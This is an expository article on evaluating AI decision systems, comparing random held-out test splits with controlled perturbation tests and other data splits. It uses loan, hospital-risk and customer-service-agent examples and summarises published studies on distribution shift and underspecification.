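# Controlled perturbation tests and random held-out splits in the evaluation of AI decision systems

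## AI decision systems and the ways they are tested

An AI decision system is a model or agent whose output decides or recommends an action on a case, such as approving a loan, raising an alarm or issuing a refund. Developers usually test such a system by setting aside a random part of the data they collected to build it, running the finished system on those cases and counting how often its answers are right. In a second kind of test, testers edit similar cases, one known change at a time, to check whether the decisions stay right. A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other.

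The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, divide the outputs of AI systems into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and count a recommendation as a decision once it takes effect automatically. For example, a hospital model's estimate that a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is 0.58 is a prediction. If the hospital adds a rule that pages a nurse whenever the score is above 0.60, the model and the rule together form a decision system. An edit to this patient's record that raises the score by 0.03 would then cause a nurse to be paged, while an edit that raises another patient's score from 0.10 to 0.40 would not.

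### A loan model, a hospital score and an agent

A loan model works on tabular data, with one row per application and one column per fact, such as income, existing debts or years in the current job. The model learns to estimate the risk of default from past rows, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid, and the lender approves applications whose estimated risk is below a threshold. The European Central Bank (ECB) reported in November 2025 that banks in its workshops use AI alongside traditional models in loan decisions, and that none used generative AI for credit scoring. The workshops covered only 13 banks, and the ECB warns against generalising to the whole sector.

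*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024. Predictive AI here means software that classifies individual patients or gives each one a risk score, such as for readmission within a month. Of the hospitals that used it, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% said they had evaluated all or most of them. For bias, 74% said they had evaluated at least some models, and 57% all or most.

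A customer-service agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or paying out a refund. A common test bed for such agents is τ-bench, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes in detail. τ-bench gives the agent a simulated customer, a database of accounts and orders for an airline or a shop, and a set of policy rules. When the conversation ends, the scorer checks whether the database is as it should be, for example whether it contains the right refund. Nobody has to judge whether the agent was polite or sounded confident.

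### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's parameters, the numbers that turn inputs into a score. They then compare versions of the model on the validation data and choose the settings that are not fitted, such as how complex the model may become. The test data provide an independent check of the finished system. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, make the same distinctions, and *Article 10* makes the three sets the basis for developing high-risk systems that learn from data. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) likens training data to a student's study guide and validation data to practice tests, which would make the test data the exam.

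Developers keep test rows separate because a flexible model can fit accidents in the rows it learns from, such as four borrowers in one postcode defaulting in the same month. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) calls a model overfit when it has captured patterns that exist only in the data used to build it. Validation scores also become unreliable, though more slowly, as developers use them to choose between models. Suppose a lender tries 200 versions of a model on 500 validation rows, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If the versions err independently, the best of them would probably score about 85% by luck alone. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the rule that a score used to choose a model is a selection criterion, and that only data that played no role in development should be called "test" data. This rule also applies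 to easily overlooked steps such as rescaling columns. If a developer computes the averages for rescaling over the whole dataset, the test rows have already influenced the model.

In a random held-out split, the developer draws the test rows at random from the same dataset as the training rows and keeps them out of training.

### The i.i.d. assumption

Using a score from a random held-out split to predict performance on future cases assumes that the training rows, test rows and future cases are all independent draws from the same distribution, P(x, y). This distribution gives the probability of each combination of the facts about a case, x, and its true outcome, y. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

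A loan model has no built-in way of telling causes from correlations. If defaulters in the training data tended to apply late at night, the model may well use the hour of application as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Under the i.i.d. assumption, this does not make the test score a worse forecast. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) points out that every correlation present at training time then returns with the same strength at test time. The assumption also brings a mathematical guarantee that the error on a large enough test set lies close to the true error. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that this guarantee holds for any model, any training algorithm and any training set. It does require a test set of independent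 draws from the population in which the system will work. Whether the developer has such a test set depends on how the data was collected, and no calculation on the dataset can prove it.

Either half of the assumption can fail. Independence fails when several rows belong to one person. Baygin and colleagues describe 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which amount to 30 cases for any claim about new people. A hospital that scores each patient every few hours has the same problem. The "identically distributed" half fails when the world or the customer base changes after training, which Sculley and colleagues treat as a truism of putting models into production. They think the harm to conventional models has often been modest. For generative AI they consider the assumption "broken beyond repair", partly because each reply in a conversation depends on the replies before it, and partly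 because the space of possible inputs is too large for anyone to check that two sets of conversations share a distribution. (Most of them work at Kaggle, which runs the competitions they recommend as the remedy, but their criticism of the assumption doesn't depend on that recommendation.) This description fits a customer-service agent well, and a random split of old chats would represent its future customers poorly.

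### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the population a system was built on and the one it is used or tested on. The standard taxonomy, which *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces to Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012, follows from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

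P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the facts about the case, and P(x | y) is the probability of those facts given the outcome. The forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Form of shift | What changes | What stays fixed in the pure case | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of default for any given application | The lender starts advertising to students, so more applicants have short credit histories. |
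| Label shift, or prior probability shift | The frequency of outcomes | What defaulters look like, and what repayers look like | The share of borrowers who default rises from 4% to 8%, with the same profiles in each group. |
| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and outcome | Neither conditional distribution | After a jump in interest rates, applicants with the same income and debts default more often. |

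Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that almost all real shifts mix the three forms in unknown proportions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often doesn't specify what happens to the factors a definition leaves out. Even standard examples can fit more than one form. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, in which a model that rates people by income slowly fails. But if a salary of $40,000 no longer indicates the same kind of borrower as it did ten years ago, the relation between income and repayment has also changed, which is concept shift.

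The forms of dataset shift are hard to separate in practice. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) examined monthly credit records on one million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020 and measured a growing shift in the inputs from the beginning. After February 2020, the total shift and the input shift stopped moving together. The paper speculates that this happened because banks and credit bureaus had stepped in to help consumers through the pandemic.

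### Editing a row on purpose

A controlled perturbation is a deliberate, documented change to a test input. The designer knows in advance how the change affects the correct decision. The original case is called the base row, and the changed copy is called the edited row. In the invented example below, a lender's written policy is to approve applicants who have missed no payments and whose debt payments are under 45% of income, and to decline anyone above that limit.

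| Field | Base row | Edited row |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Monthly debt payments | $600 | **$2,600** |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 15% | **65%** |
| Years in current job | 6 | 6 |
| Missed payments, last two years | 0 | 0 |
| Correct decision | Approve | **Decline** |

The designer chose to change only the debt payments, but their share of income had to change too. If it had stayed at 15%, the row would have contradicted itself, and the test would have measured how the model handles impossible applications. The correct decision for the edited row comes from the policy, because no such borrower ever existed and there is no repayment record to consult. For the same reason, someone has to supply the right answer for any edited row by rule or by argument.

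Other edits should not change the decision, such as writing the date of birth in a different format or, for a hospital score, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit with the correct unit label. But for an agent working under a 30-day refund policy, moving the purchase date from 29 days ago to 31 days ago should change a refund to a refusal. The basic measure for all of these edits is the flip rate, the share of base rows whose decision changes after the edit. A flip is an error when only the date format changes but correct when the purchase date moves past the refund limit, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of edit produced it.

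An editing procedure can also change more than its designer specified. Sculley and colleagues recall a competition to detect artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings. The organisers injected the signals themselves and took care to match their averages and spreads to those of the background, but their code computed the injected signals at 16-bit precision while the background was at 32-bit. The tiny numerical difference that resulted was enough to tell the two classes apart.

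### Stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests

Controlled perturbation tests are a form of stress test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study how models with equal held-out scores can behave differently elsewhere. They define a stress test as an evaluation on specially designed inputs that could disprove a stated expectation about the system, and they distinguish three kinds.

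A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some feature, without changing any rows, and compares the system's scores on the parts. For example, it can check whether a loan model does as well for applicants under 25 as for those over 60.

A shifted test shows whether the average score drops on a population that differs from the training population in a specific way. The tester can collect that population, for example by taking applications from another region, or create it by applying one transformation to every row of the existing test set.

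In a contrastive test, the tester builds matched sets, each containing versions of one base input, and checks whether the model's outputs within each set relate as they should. If a transformation should preserve the correct answer, any disagreement within a set is evidence against the model.

A tester can use controlled perturbations in either a shifted or a contrastive test, and the choice affects what the tester finds out. Suppose a loan model is right on 90 of 100 base rows. The tester changes the date format in all of them, which should make no difference, and the model is again right on 90. The model passes the shifted test because its accuracy is unchanged. A contrastive test, which compares each row with its edited version, could show that five decisions went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, a flip rate of 10%. D'Amour and colleagues make the general point that averaging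 can obscure such patterns.

### Perturbations, adversarial examples and noise

Two other ways of changing inputs look much like controlled perturbation on the page. The difference lies in how the tester picks the change.

An adversarial example is an input changed in a way that someone found by searching for what makes a particular model fail, so the change is specific to that model. In a mathematical analysis of a simple neural network, D'Amour and colleagues constructed a small shift of the inputs against one model. The shift roughly tripled that model's error but barely changed the error of a second model with the same held-out performance. The designer of a controlled perturbation instead chooses the change for reasons related to the task, before seeing the model's answers, and can apply the same edit to any number of models.

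Random noise is a change made by chance, without regard to the model or the meaning of the case, such as raising or lowering every income in the table by a random amount of up to 2%. The correct decision stays the same for most applicants, but it may change for someone just under a lender's income limit. A tester who never checks for such changes will count some correct decisions as errors.

The results also mean different things. A flip rate under a controlled perturbation estimates how often one specified change alters decisions in the kind of cases the base rows represent. A successful adversarial search proves that at least one damaging change exists, but not how often that change would occur by accident. A noise score averages over many small changes at once, so a drop in it does not identify the column responsible. These categories can overlap. A designer can keep noise small enough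 that the correct answer provably stays the same, or take a failure found by an adversarial search, work out the correct decision and add the edit to a fixed test set. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation, concludes that the choice between typical test cases and ones that probe for failure has no single right answer and should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

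Someone deciding whether to trust a loan model, a risk score or an agent faces three questions. What can evaluators learn from edited rows that they can't learn from a random held-out split? How far do results on tidy edited rows carry over to the inputs a deployed system receives, with their errors, gaps and unexpected formats? And what must the designer of a perturbation test report so that readers can tell which populations, changes and conditions the result covers?

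## What a random held-out score and a perturbation score each estimate

Suppose a lender trains two models on records of past borrowers, half of whom repaid and half of whom defaulted. Model A approves anyone whose debt ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income) is below a cut-off. Model B approves everyone who applied online and declines everyone who applied at a branch. The application channel has no effect on repayment. It predicts repayment in these records only because the lender had promoted its online form to customers with a good history. On 1,000 held-out rows, each model is right 950 times, where "right" means approving a borrower who repaid or declining one who defaulted.

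That 95% is an average over the rows that happened to fall into the test set. The lender wants to know the average over all the cases that could have fallen there. For a model f and a population P of cases x with true outcomes y, the expected error is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

where ℓ is the loss, the penalty for answering f(x) when the truth is y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, R_P(f) is the share of cases in P that the model gets wrong, and its accuracy on P is one minus that share.

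*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the step from the test-set average to the expected error as an inference that depends on the i.i.d. assumption, on keeping the test rows out of development, and on having enough test rows. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. With time series, for instance, a weaker assumption such as stationarity (statistical behaviour stays constant over time) can replace independent draws.

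### How close the held-out score is to the truth

Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of bounded quantities, settles how many rows are enough. For n test rows and any margin ε, it guarantees that

Probability(|test accuracy − accuracy on P| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

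With 1,000 rows, ε is about 4.3 percentage points, so the lender can place the accuracy of each model on P between 90.7% and 99.3%. With 10,000 rows, ε is about 1.4 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many rows. The interval is this wide because it has to hold whatever the model's true accuracy is. If the lender instead uses the textbook variance of a proportion, θ(1 − θ)/n, with θ = 0.95, 1,000 rows give a margin of about 1.4 points, though only as an approximation.

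Reusing the test rows to choose between models undermines this guarantee, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the size of the problem. If a developer fixes k models before seeing any results on the n test rows, the error margin that covers all of them is on the order of √(log(k)/n). If the developer instead uses earlier scores to build each new model, the bias can reach the order of √(k/n). For 200 models and 1,000 rows, these are about 7 and 45 percentage points, ignoring constants. The second figure is a worst case, and the 2019 paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks stayed useful despite years of reuse.

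P is the only population in the formula. A lender with a million held-out rows from 2024 could determine a model's accuracy on that year's applicants to within 0.14 percentage points. More rows from 2024 would narrow the interval, but it still wouldn't apply to applicants from other years. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that the bound is not guaranteed to hold when the test rows come from one distribution and the expected error refers to another.

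Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step to other data an extrapolation, which needs separate evidence that performance holds steady across related problems and populations. For image classifiers, they find much stronger evidence that the order of the models holds than that their absolute scores do, since those scores tend to drop sharply on new data. If one model scored better on held-out rows, a lender might therefore hope that it would also be better in production, even if both got worse, but A and B are tied on those rows.

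### Underspecification and structural conflict

Let F be the set of all models that a training procedure could return. With a small tolerance t, the models that are nearly as good as possible on P form the set

F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ (lowest error on P in F) + t }

The procedure is underspecified if F* contains models that behave differently away from P, meaning that for some f and g in F*, R_Q(f) and R_Q(g) are far apart on another population Q that matters in practice. A held-out score can't separate such models, because models in F* have nearly equal errors on P by definition. D'Amour and colleagues stress that the choice between them then depends on details such as the random seed, which developers pick for convenience.

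Both loan models can belong to F*. Suppose that the debt-ratio cut-off and the channel err independently, and equally often for repayers and defaulters. The two signals then agree in 90.5% of cases, where a model that reads both can do no better than follow them. In the other 9.5% they disagree and each is right half the time, so it makes no difference which one the model follows. The best achievable accuracy from the two signals is therefore 95%, and A, B and any mixture of them all reach it.

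D'Amour and colleagues use a simulated epidemic to show how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. In a standard model of an outbreak, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference, not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.6, D = 2 and β = 0.2, D = 10 both give growth of 10% a day, but about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first outbreak and about 15% at the peak of the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would measure the growth rate more precisely but would not distinguish the two outbreaks. In the paper's own simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

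Held-out scores can fail to rank models reliably on real data as well as in simulations. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic risk scores for pressure inside the eye, using data mostly from British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' performance on held-out British data and their performance on people outside that group was only 0.135.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with structural conflict, in which the model that does best on P has to use the shortcut. If the channel in the loan example matched the outcome in 97% of the records, while the debt ratio stayed at 95%, B would have the lower error on P, and selecting by a random held-out score would favour it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that were not in the photograph,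 in which case a model that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on that data. In use, however, the model would help make the diagnosis before anyone had drawn the ink.

A developer can distinguish structural conflict from underspecification by training the same model several times with different random seeds and stress-testing each copy. The copies should share the defect if the problem is structural conflict, but some should fail much worse than others if it is underspecification. The remedies also differ. In the original example, the lender can discard B and keep A without losing any held-out accuracy. In the 97% version, A scores two points lower on the held-out rows, so a lender that judges models by that score alone would never choose it.

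### Swapping the channel in every row

Now the lender edits the 1,000 test rows, swapping "branch" and "online". Because the channel has no effect on repayment, the correct decision for each edited row is the same as for its base row. Model A doesn't read the channel, so its flip rate is 0% and its accuracy stays at 95%. Model B reverses every decision, so its flip rate is 100% and its accuracy falls to 5%.

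These scores also estimate an expected value, over the population P_T that would result from applying the edit T to every case in P. When the base rows are independent draws from P, the Hoeffding margin of 4.3 points applies to both the edited accuracy and the flip rate. But in P_T, online applicants mostly default and branch applicants mostly repay. The lender has never had a customer population like this and has no reason to expect one.

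An ordinary breakdown of the held-out rows would probably have missed the shortcut. If the lender scores branch and online applicants separately, B is right on 95% of each group. The lender would also have to split each group by outcome to see that B is wrong on all 50 rows where the channel predicts the wrong outcome. An accuracy measured on 50 rows has a Hoeffding margin of 19 points. After the swap there are 950 such rows, and the margin is 4.4 points. Editing can produce as many examples of a rare condition as there are suitable base rows, whereas a random split would have to be very large to contain that many.

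A low flip rate is not enough to recommend a model. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "dog" to every picture, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. A loan model that approves everybody would likewise have a flip rate of zero, but it would be right only half the time on the lender's balanced records.

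### Production accuracy as a weighted sum

After launch, the lender opens the online form to everyone, and the channel now matches the outcome in only 70% of cases. In 10% of applications, the debt ratio is unreadable, for example because a payslip was badly scanned. Nobody tested for this, and model A is right on half of these applications. Model A's accuracy in production is therefore 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, and model B's is 70%.

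Both results follow from one formula. Divide all cases into conditions c that don't overlap and together cover everything. Then the accuracy of model f on a population Q is

Accuracy_Q(f) = Σ_c w_Q(c) · a(f, c)

where w_Q(c) is the share of cases in Q that fall under condition c, and a(f, c) is the model's accuracy on those cases. The table assumes that unreadable ratios are equally common whether or not the channel matches the outcome.

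| Condition | Share of held-out rows | Share of swapped rows | Share in production | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio readable, channel matches outcome | 95% | 5% | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| Ratio readable, channel misleads | 5% | 95% | 27% | 95% | 0% |
| Ratio unreadable, channel matches outcome | 0% | 0% | 7% | 50% | 100% |
| Ratio unreadable, channel misleads | 0% | 0% | 3% | 50% | 0% |
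| **Accuracy of A** | 95% | 95% | 90.5% | | |
| **Accuracy of B** | 95% | 5% | 70% | | |

The swap changed only how often the channel misleads. The result shows the lender that B depends entirely on the channel, a property of the model that persists in production. The 5% score is not a forecast of B's production accuracy, which it misses by 65 points, compared with 25 points for the held-out score. Averaging the two scores would amount to guessing that the channel misleads half the time. Neither test contained unreadable ratios, so the lender had no evidence about A's weakness on them and would have to say so when reporting the result.

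The weights for production can come only from data on production. Software engineers call these weights, the probabilities that the next input will be of each kind, the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues use the same weighted sum, with errors in place of accuracies, to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use. They divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell share one correct answer, estimate each cell's error rate and weight, and include the uncertainty of both in the final estimate. Even a toy problem with two features needed 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and a third feature divided as finely would bring the count to more than 15 million. They concede that their simplifying assumption, that the existing data represent the operational profile, may not hold in practice because developers often deliberately collect equal numbers of each category,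 and it does not hold for the lender's half-and-half records.

Uncertainty about the weights doesn't shrink when the tester adds edited rows. If the lender knows only that the channel will match the outcome in somewhere between 60% and 80% of cases, then B's production accuracy is somewhere between 60% and 80%, even after a million swaps. The order of the models depends on the weights as well. Had the channel kept matching in 93% of production cases, B would have been ahead of A by 2.5 points, shortcut and all. (A lender might still refuse to use it, since the next marketing campaign could change the 93%.)

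### Estimating averages and finding failures

A perturbation score may be useful even if it doesn't forecast production accuracy. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that forecasting an average is too narrow a purpose for testing. An average over test rows gives every row the same weight, so it mostly reflects common cases. It also ignores context, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not there is a cyclist in the picture. And it treats all errors alike, although it is much worse for a driving system to misclassify a pedestrian than a can on the street. A system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the last 1%. They argue that testing on shifted data has the same problem, because it still measures the likelihood of error against some reference distribution. They want testers to write cases for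 specific corner conditions, as programmers do in unit tests, and to rank failures by severity.

Their paper argues its case without an experiment, but arithmetic supports the point about rare cases. If a combination of fields occurs once in 100,000 applications, a random test set of 10,000 rows has about a 90% chance of not containing it. A tester who thinks of the combination can write the row by hand. The complaint about severity is easier to address, and the lender can still use an average. The lender can multiply each kind of error by its cost, so that approving a defaulter counts for, say, ten times as much as declining someone who would have repaid. This gives an expected loss in money instead of an error rate, but calculating it still requires the same weights.

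Software engineers had been having much the same dispute for decades. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, in which the tester looks for failures, from operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs with the frequencies expected in use and sees whether failures appear. One school of developers wanted to drop debug testing almost entirely, a suggestion that, according to the paper, "profoundly disturbed" people who wrote flight-control software. The paper criticizes debug testing for giving the tester no technically defensible estimate of reliability. Debug testing may also find many failures that almost never occur in use. Suppose testers find 30 faults in one system, each triggered by one input in a million, and a single fault in another, triggered by one input in a hundred. The first system looks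 30 times worse by fault count, but in use it fails on 0.003% of inputs, while the second fails on 1%.

Frankl and colleagues compare the methods by how reliable a program is after its developers have fixed every failure that testing found. They construct some cases in which operational testing does better and others in which it does worse. Operational testing also works as intended only if its inputs are representative. Their analysis doesn't account for the severity of failures, though they note that one could apply it separately to each severity level. It also assumes that a repair removes a failure permanently, which is a safer assumption for a line of code than for a retrained model.

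Their objection is fairly strong for the loan models. Swapping the application channel caused hundreds of failures in B and no new ones in A. Blanking out the debt ratio instead would have dropped A to 50% and left B at 95%. The first edit favors A and the second favors B, so the tester needs to know how often each kind of case occurs in production to choose between the models. Failures without frequencies therefore can't rank systems in general, but they can show that a system breaks a rule. If the lender's policy forbids decisions based on the application channel, a single decision that flips when the channel is swapped proves that B breaks the policy, however often the channel misleads in production.

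A tester who has unedited inputs from production can find failures and get an unbiased average from the same test. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, select rows on which they expect the model to fail, for example because its confidence is low or because the row is unlike the training data. They then correct the estimate for the uneven selection. In a simpler version with invented numbers, a model has high confidence on 9,000 of 10,000 production rows and is wrong on 1% of them. It has low confidence on the other 1,000 and is wrong on 30% of those, so its overall error is 3.9%. A random sample of 200 rows would contain about 8 errors, while a sample of 100 rows from each group would contain about 31. Weighting the two groups' error rates by their shares of production, 0.9 and 0.1, still gives 3.9% on average.

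DeepEST chooses test rows adaptively. After the first row, it usually picks the next one by its links to rows already chosen, so that it can follow a cluster of likely failures. With a probability of 20%, it picks at random instead to avoid getting stuck. In experiments with four neural networks and three datasets, Guerriero and colleagues found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods did with the same number of test rows, and their accuracy estimates were about as precise. *DeepSample* (2024) also aims for an unbiased estimate with low variance and as many exposed failures as possible.

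Sampling of this kind can't cover a condition that is missing from the production data, such as a document format that the lender will start accepting next year. Someone still has to edit a row to test that condition. Sampling also requires a correct answer for every selected row. People can label photographs quickly, but a lender may wait years to learn whether an approved borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

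## Evidence from dividing the same data in different ways

A developer with only one dataset can test how well a model performs on a different population without editing or collecting any rows. The developer holds out rows that differ from the rest in a known way, such as every application from the north of the country, and trains the model on the remaining rows. A score well below the one from a random split suggests that the model relies on patterns that don't carry over to the held-out group.

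Each new division of the data requires training a new model, so these studies test a training procedure rather than a finished system. For example, a lender that holds out its northern applicants learns how well a model trained only on its other applicants would work for them, but the model it deploys will probably have northern applicants in its training data.

### How the splits differ

| Split | Which rows go into the test set | Example with loan applications |
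|---|---|---|
| Random | Rows drawn at random from the whole dataset | Any 10% of applications |
| Standard | A fixed set that everyone who uses the dataset shares | The last tenth of a published file |
| Length-based | The longest inputs | Applications with the longest written explanations |
| Time-based | The most recent rows | Applications from 2024, after training on 2022 and 2023 |
| Group-based | Every row from one or more groups | All applicants in the north |
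| Adversarial | A cluster of rows that is as different as possible from the training rows | Self-employed applicants with several mortgages |

Adversarial splits don't have to involve any model's mistakes, which sets them apart from the adversarial examples described earlier. They do need a measure of how far apart two sets of rows are. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, use the Wasserstein distance. If each row is a point in space, this is the least total movement that would turn one set of points into the other. Finding the division with the largest distance is computationally intractable, so they approximate it:

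1. Compute the distances between rows and store them in a tree, which makes it quick to look up any row's neighbours.
2. Pick one row at random as the centre of the test set.
3. Put its k nearest neighbours in the test set, where k is the number of test rows wanted.
4. Train and validate the model on all the other rows, then score it on the test set.
5. Repeat with new centres and average the scores. Søgaard and colleagues average over five runs.

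The test set is then a cluster of similar cases, and the model has seen few like them in training. Because the centres are random, the procedure finds hard splits but not necessarily the hardest one.

### Random splits compared with new text

Gorman and Bedrick (2019) made the case for random splits in *We need to talk about standard splits* by comparing six taggers, programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They reproduced the taggers' published ranking on the standard split of a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles, with a significant difference between every pair. They then retrained the taggers on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger, which had beaten LAPOS on the standard split, was significantly better than LAPOS on only one of the 20. They warned that researchers who share one fixed test set may overfit to it, and recommended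 random splits for comparing systems. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later ranked six taggers on two datasets by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set.

Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits. Gorman and Bedrick suggest this is because they shuffled individual sentences, which can put sentences from one article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article but only once in the test set.

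Søgaard and colleagues objected that users care about text outside the corpus. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on different splits with scores on new samples of text from similar sources, which a user would expect the system to handle. For headlines, emoji and news, the new samples were later items from the same collection. For the tagger, they were articles from another news agency, Xinhua. These articles were not very different from the original corpus. A simple classifier could tell two sections of the corpus apart with 64% accuracy, and one of those sections from the Xinhua articles with 69%.

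To compare results across samples of different difficulty, Søgaard and colleagues report error reduction:

r = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the system's performance and b is that of a baseline, usually random guessing. A value of 1 means that the system removes all of the baseline's errors, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline.

| Task | Random | Length-based | Adversarial | New samples |
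|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word probe | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Bigram-shift probe | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality estimation (size of error, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

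Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks, length-based splits in five and adversarial splits in four. The largest gap was in the bigram-shift probe, in which a simple classifier uses a sentence encoding from the language model BERT to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The classifier's error reduction over the baseline was 0.808 on random splits and 0.450 on new samples. If the baseline is right half the time, these figures correspond to accuracies of 90.4% and 72.5%.

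For each kind of split, Søgaard and colleagues also averaged the squared gap between its scores and the scores on new samples. They report 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for adversarial ones. (The published figure for standard splits, 0.179, matches the average absolute gap instead. The average squared gap is 0.050 over the five tasks that have a standard split, against 0.042 for random splits on the same five.)

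The advantage of adversarial splits depends heavily on two tasks. The word and bigram-shift probes account for nearly 90% of the total squared gap for random splits, and their new samples came from a different collection of books. Without these two tasks, the average squared gap is about 0.005 for random splits and 0.004 for adversarial ones. For headlines and emoji, the random split's results were closer to those on the new samples.

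Random splits also produced one wrong ranking. When Søgaard and colleagues removed a layer from the tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample, so a developer who relied on random splits would have kept the layer.

Part of the problem is that language changes over time. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline generator on news from 1994–1998 and another on news from 1999–2003, then tested both on news from 2004. On ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a generated headline shares with the real one, the model trained on older news scored 0.161 and the other scored 0.208. Copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110, so the model trained on older news had only about half the other's advantage over copying. One cause of the gap was that "US" had largely replaced "U.S." in headlines.

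### Morphological segmentation in 19 languages

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, favor random splits. They studied morphological segmentation, or dividing a word into its meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". For each of 19 languages, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as a "new" sample. They divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially, and trained four models. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false parts.

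When Liu and Dorr drew the new samples at random, scores on the random evaluation sets matched the average scores on the new samples to two decimal places. The best model, for instance, scored 0.80 on both. Scores on the adversarial evaluation sets were 0.03 to 0.08 too low.

This result follows almost directly from the i.i.d. assumption, since the evaluation set and the new sample are both random draws from one list of words. The experiment therefore can't show whether random splits predict performance on words from other sources. Liu and Dorr acknowledge that they couldn't find data from separate domains for these languages.

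When they also drew new samples adversarially, the order reversed, with scores from random splits too high by 0.15 on average and scores from adversarial splits too high by 0.09. Søgaard and colleagues had also found adversarial splits closer on average when their new samples came from other sources or later dates. The two studies' findings therefore agree more than their recommendations do. A split gives a good forecast when its test rows differ from the training rows in the same way and by about the same amount as future cases will.

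Liu and Dorr have two other reasons for preferring random splits. Models trained on them did better on the new samples. On the adversarial samples, for example, the best model scored 0.65 with random splits, against 0.59 without them. This is a good reason to train on varied data, but it doesn't make the score from a random test set more accurate. Random splits also predicted the order of the four models slightly more often, in 91.5% of cases against 90.3% for random new samples, and in 78.7% against 75.8% for adversarial ones. These differences are small, and the order was easier to predict because the same model usually won in every language and Liu and Dorr counted the two most common rankings as one.

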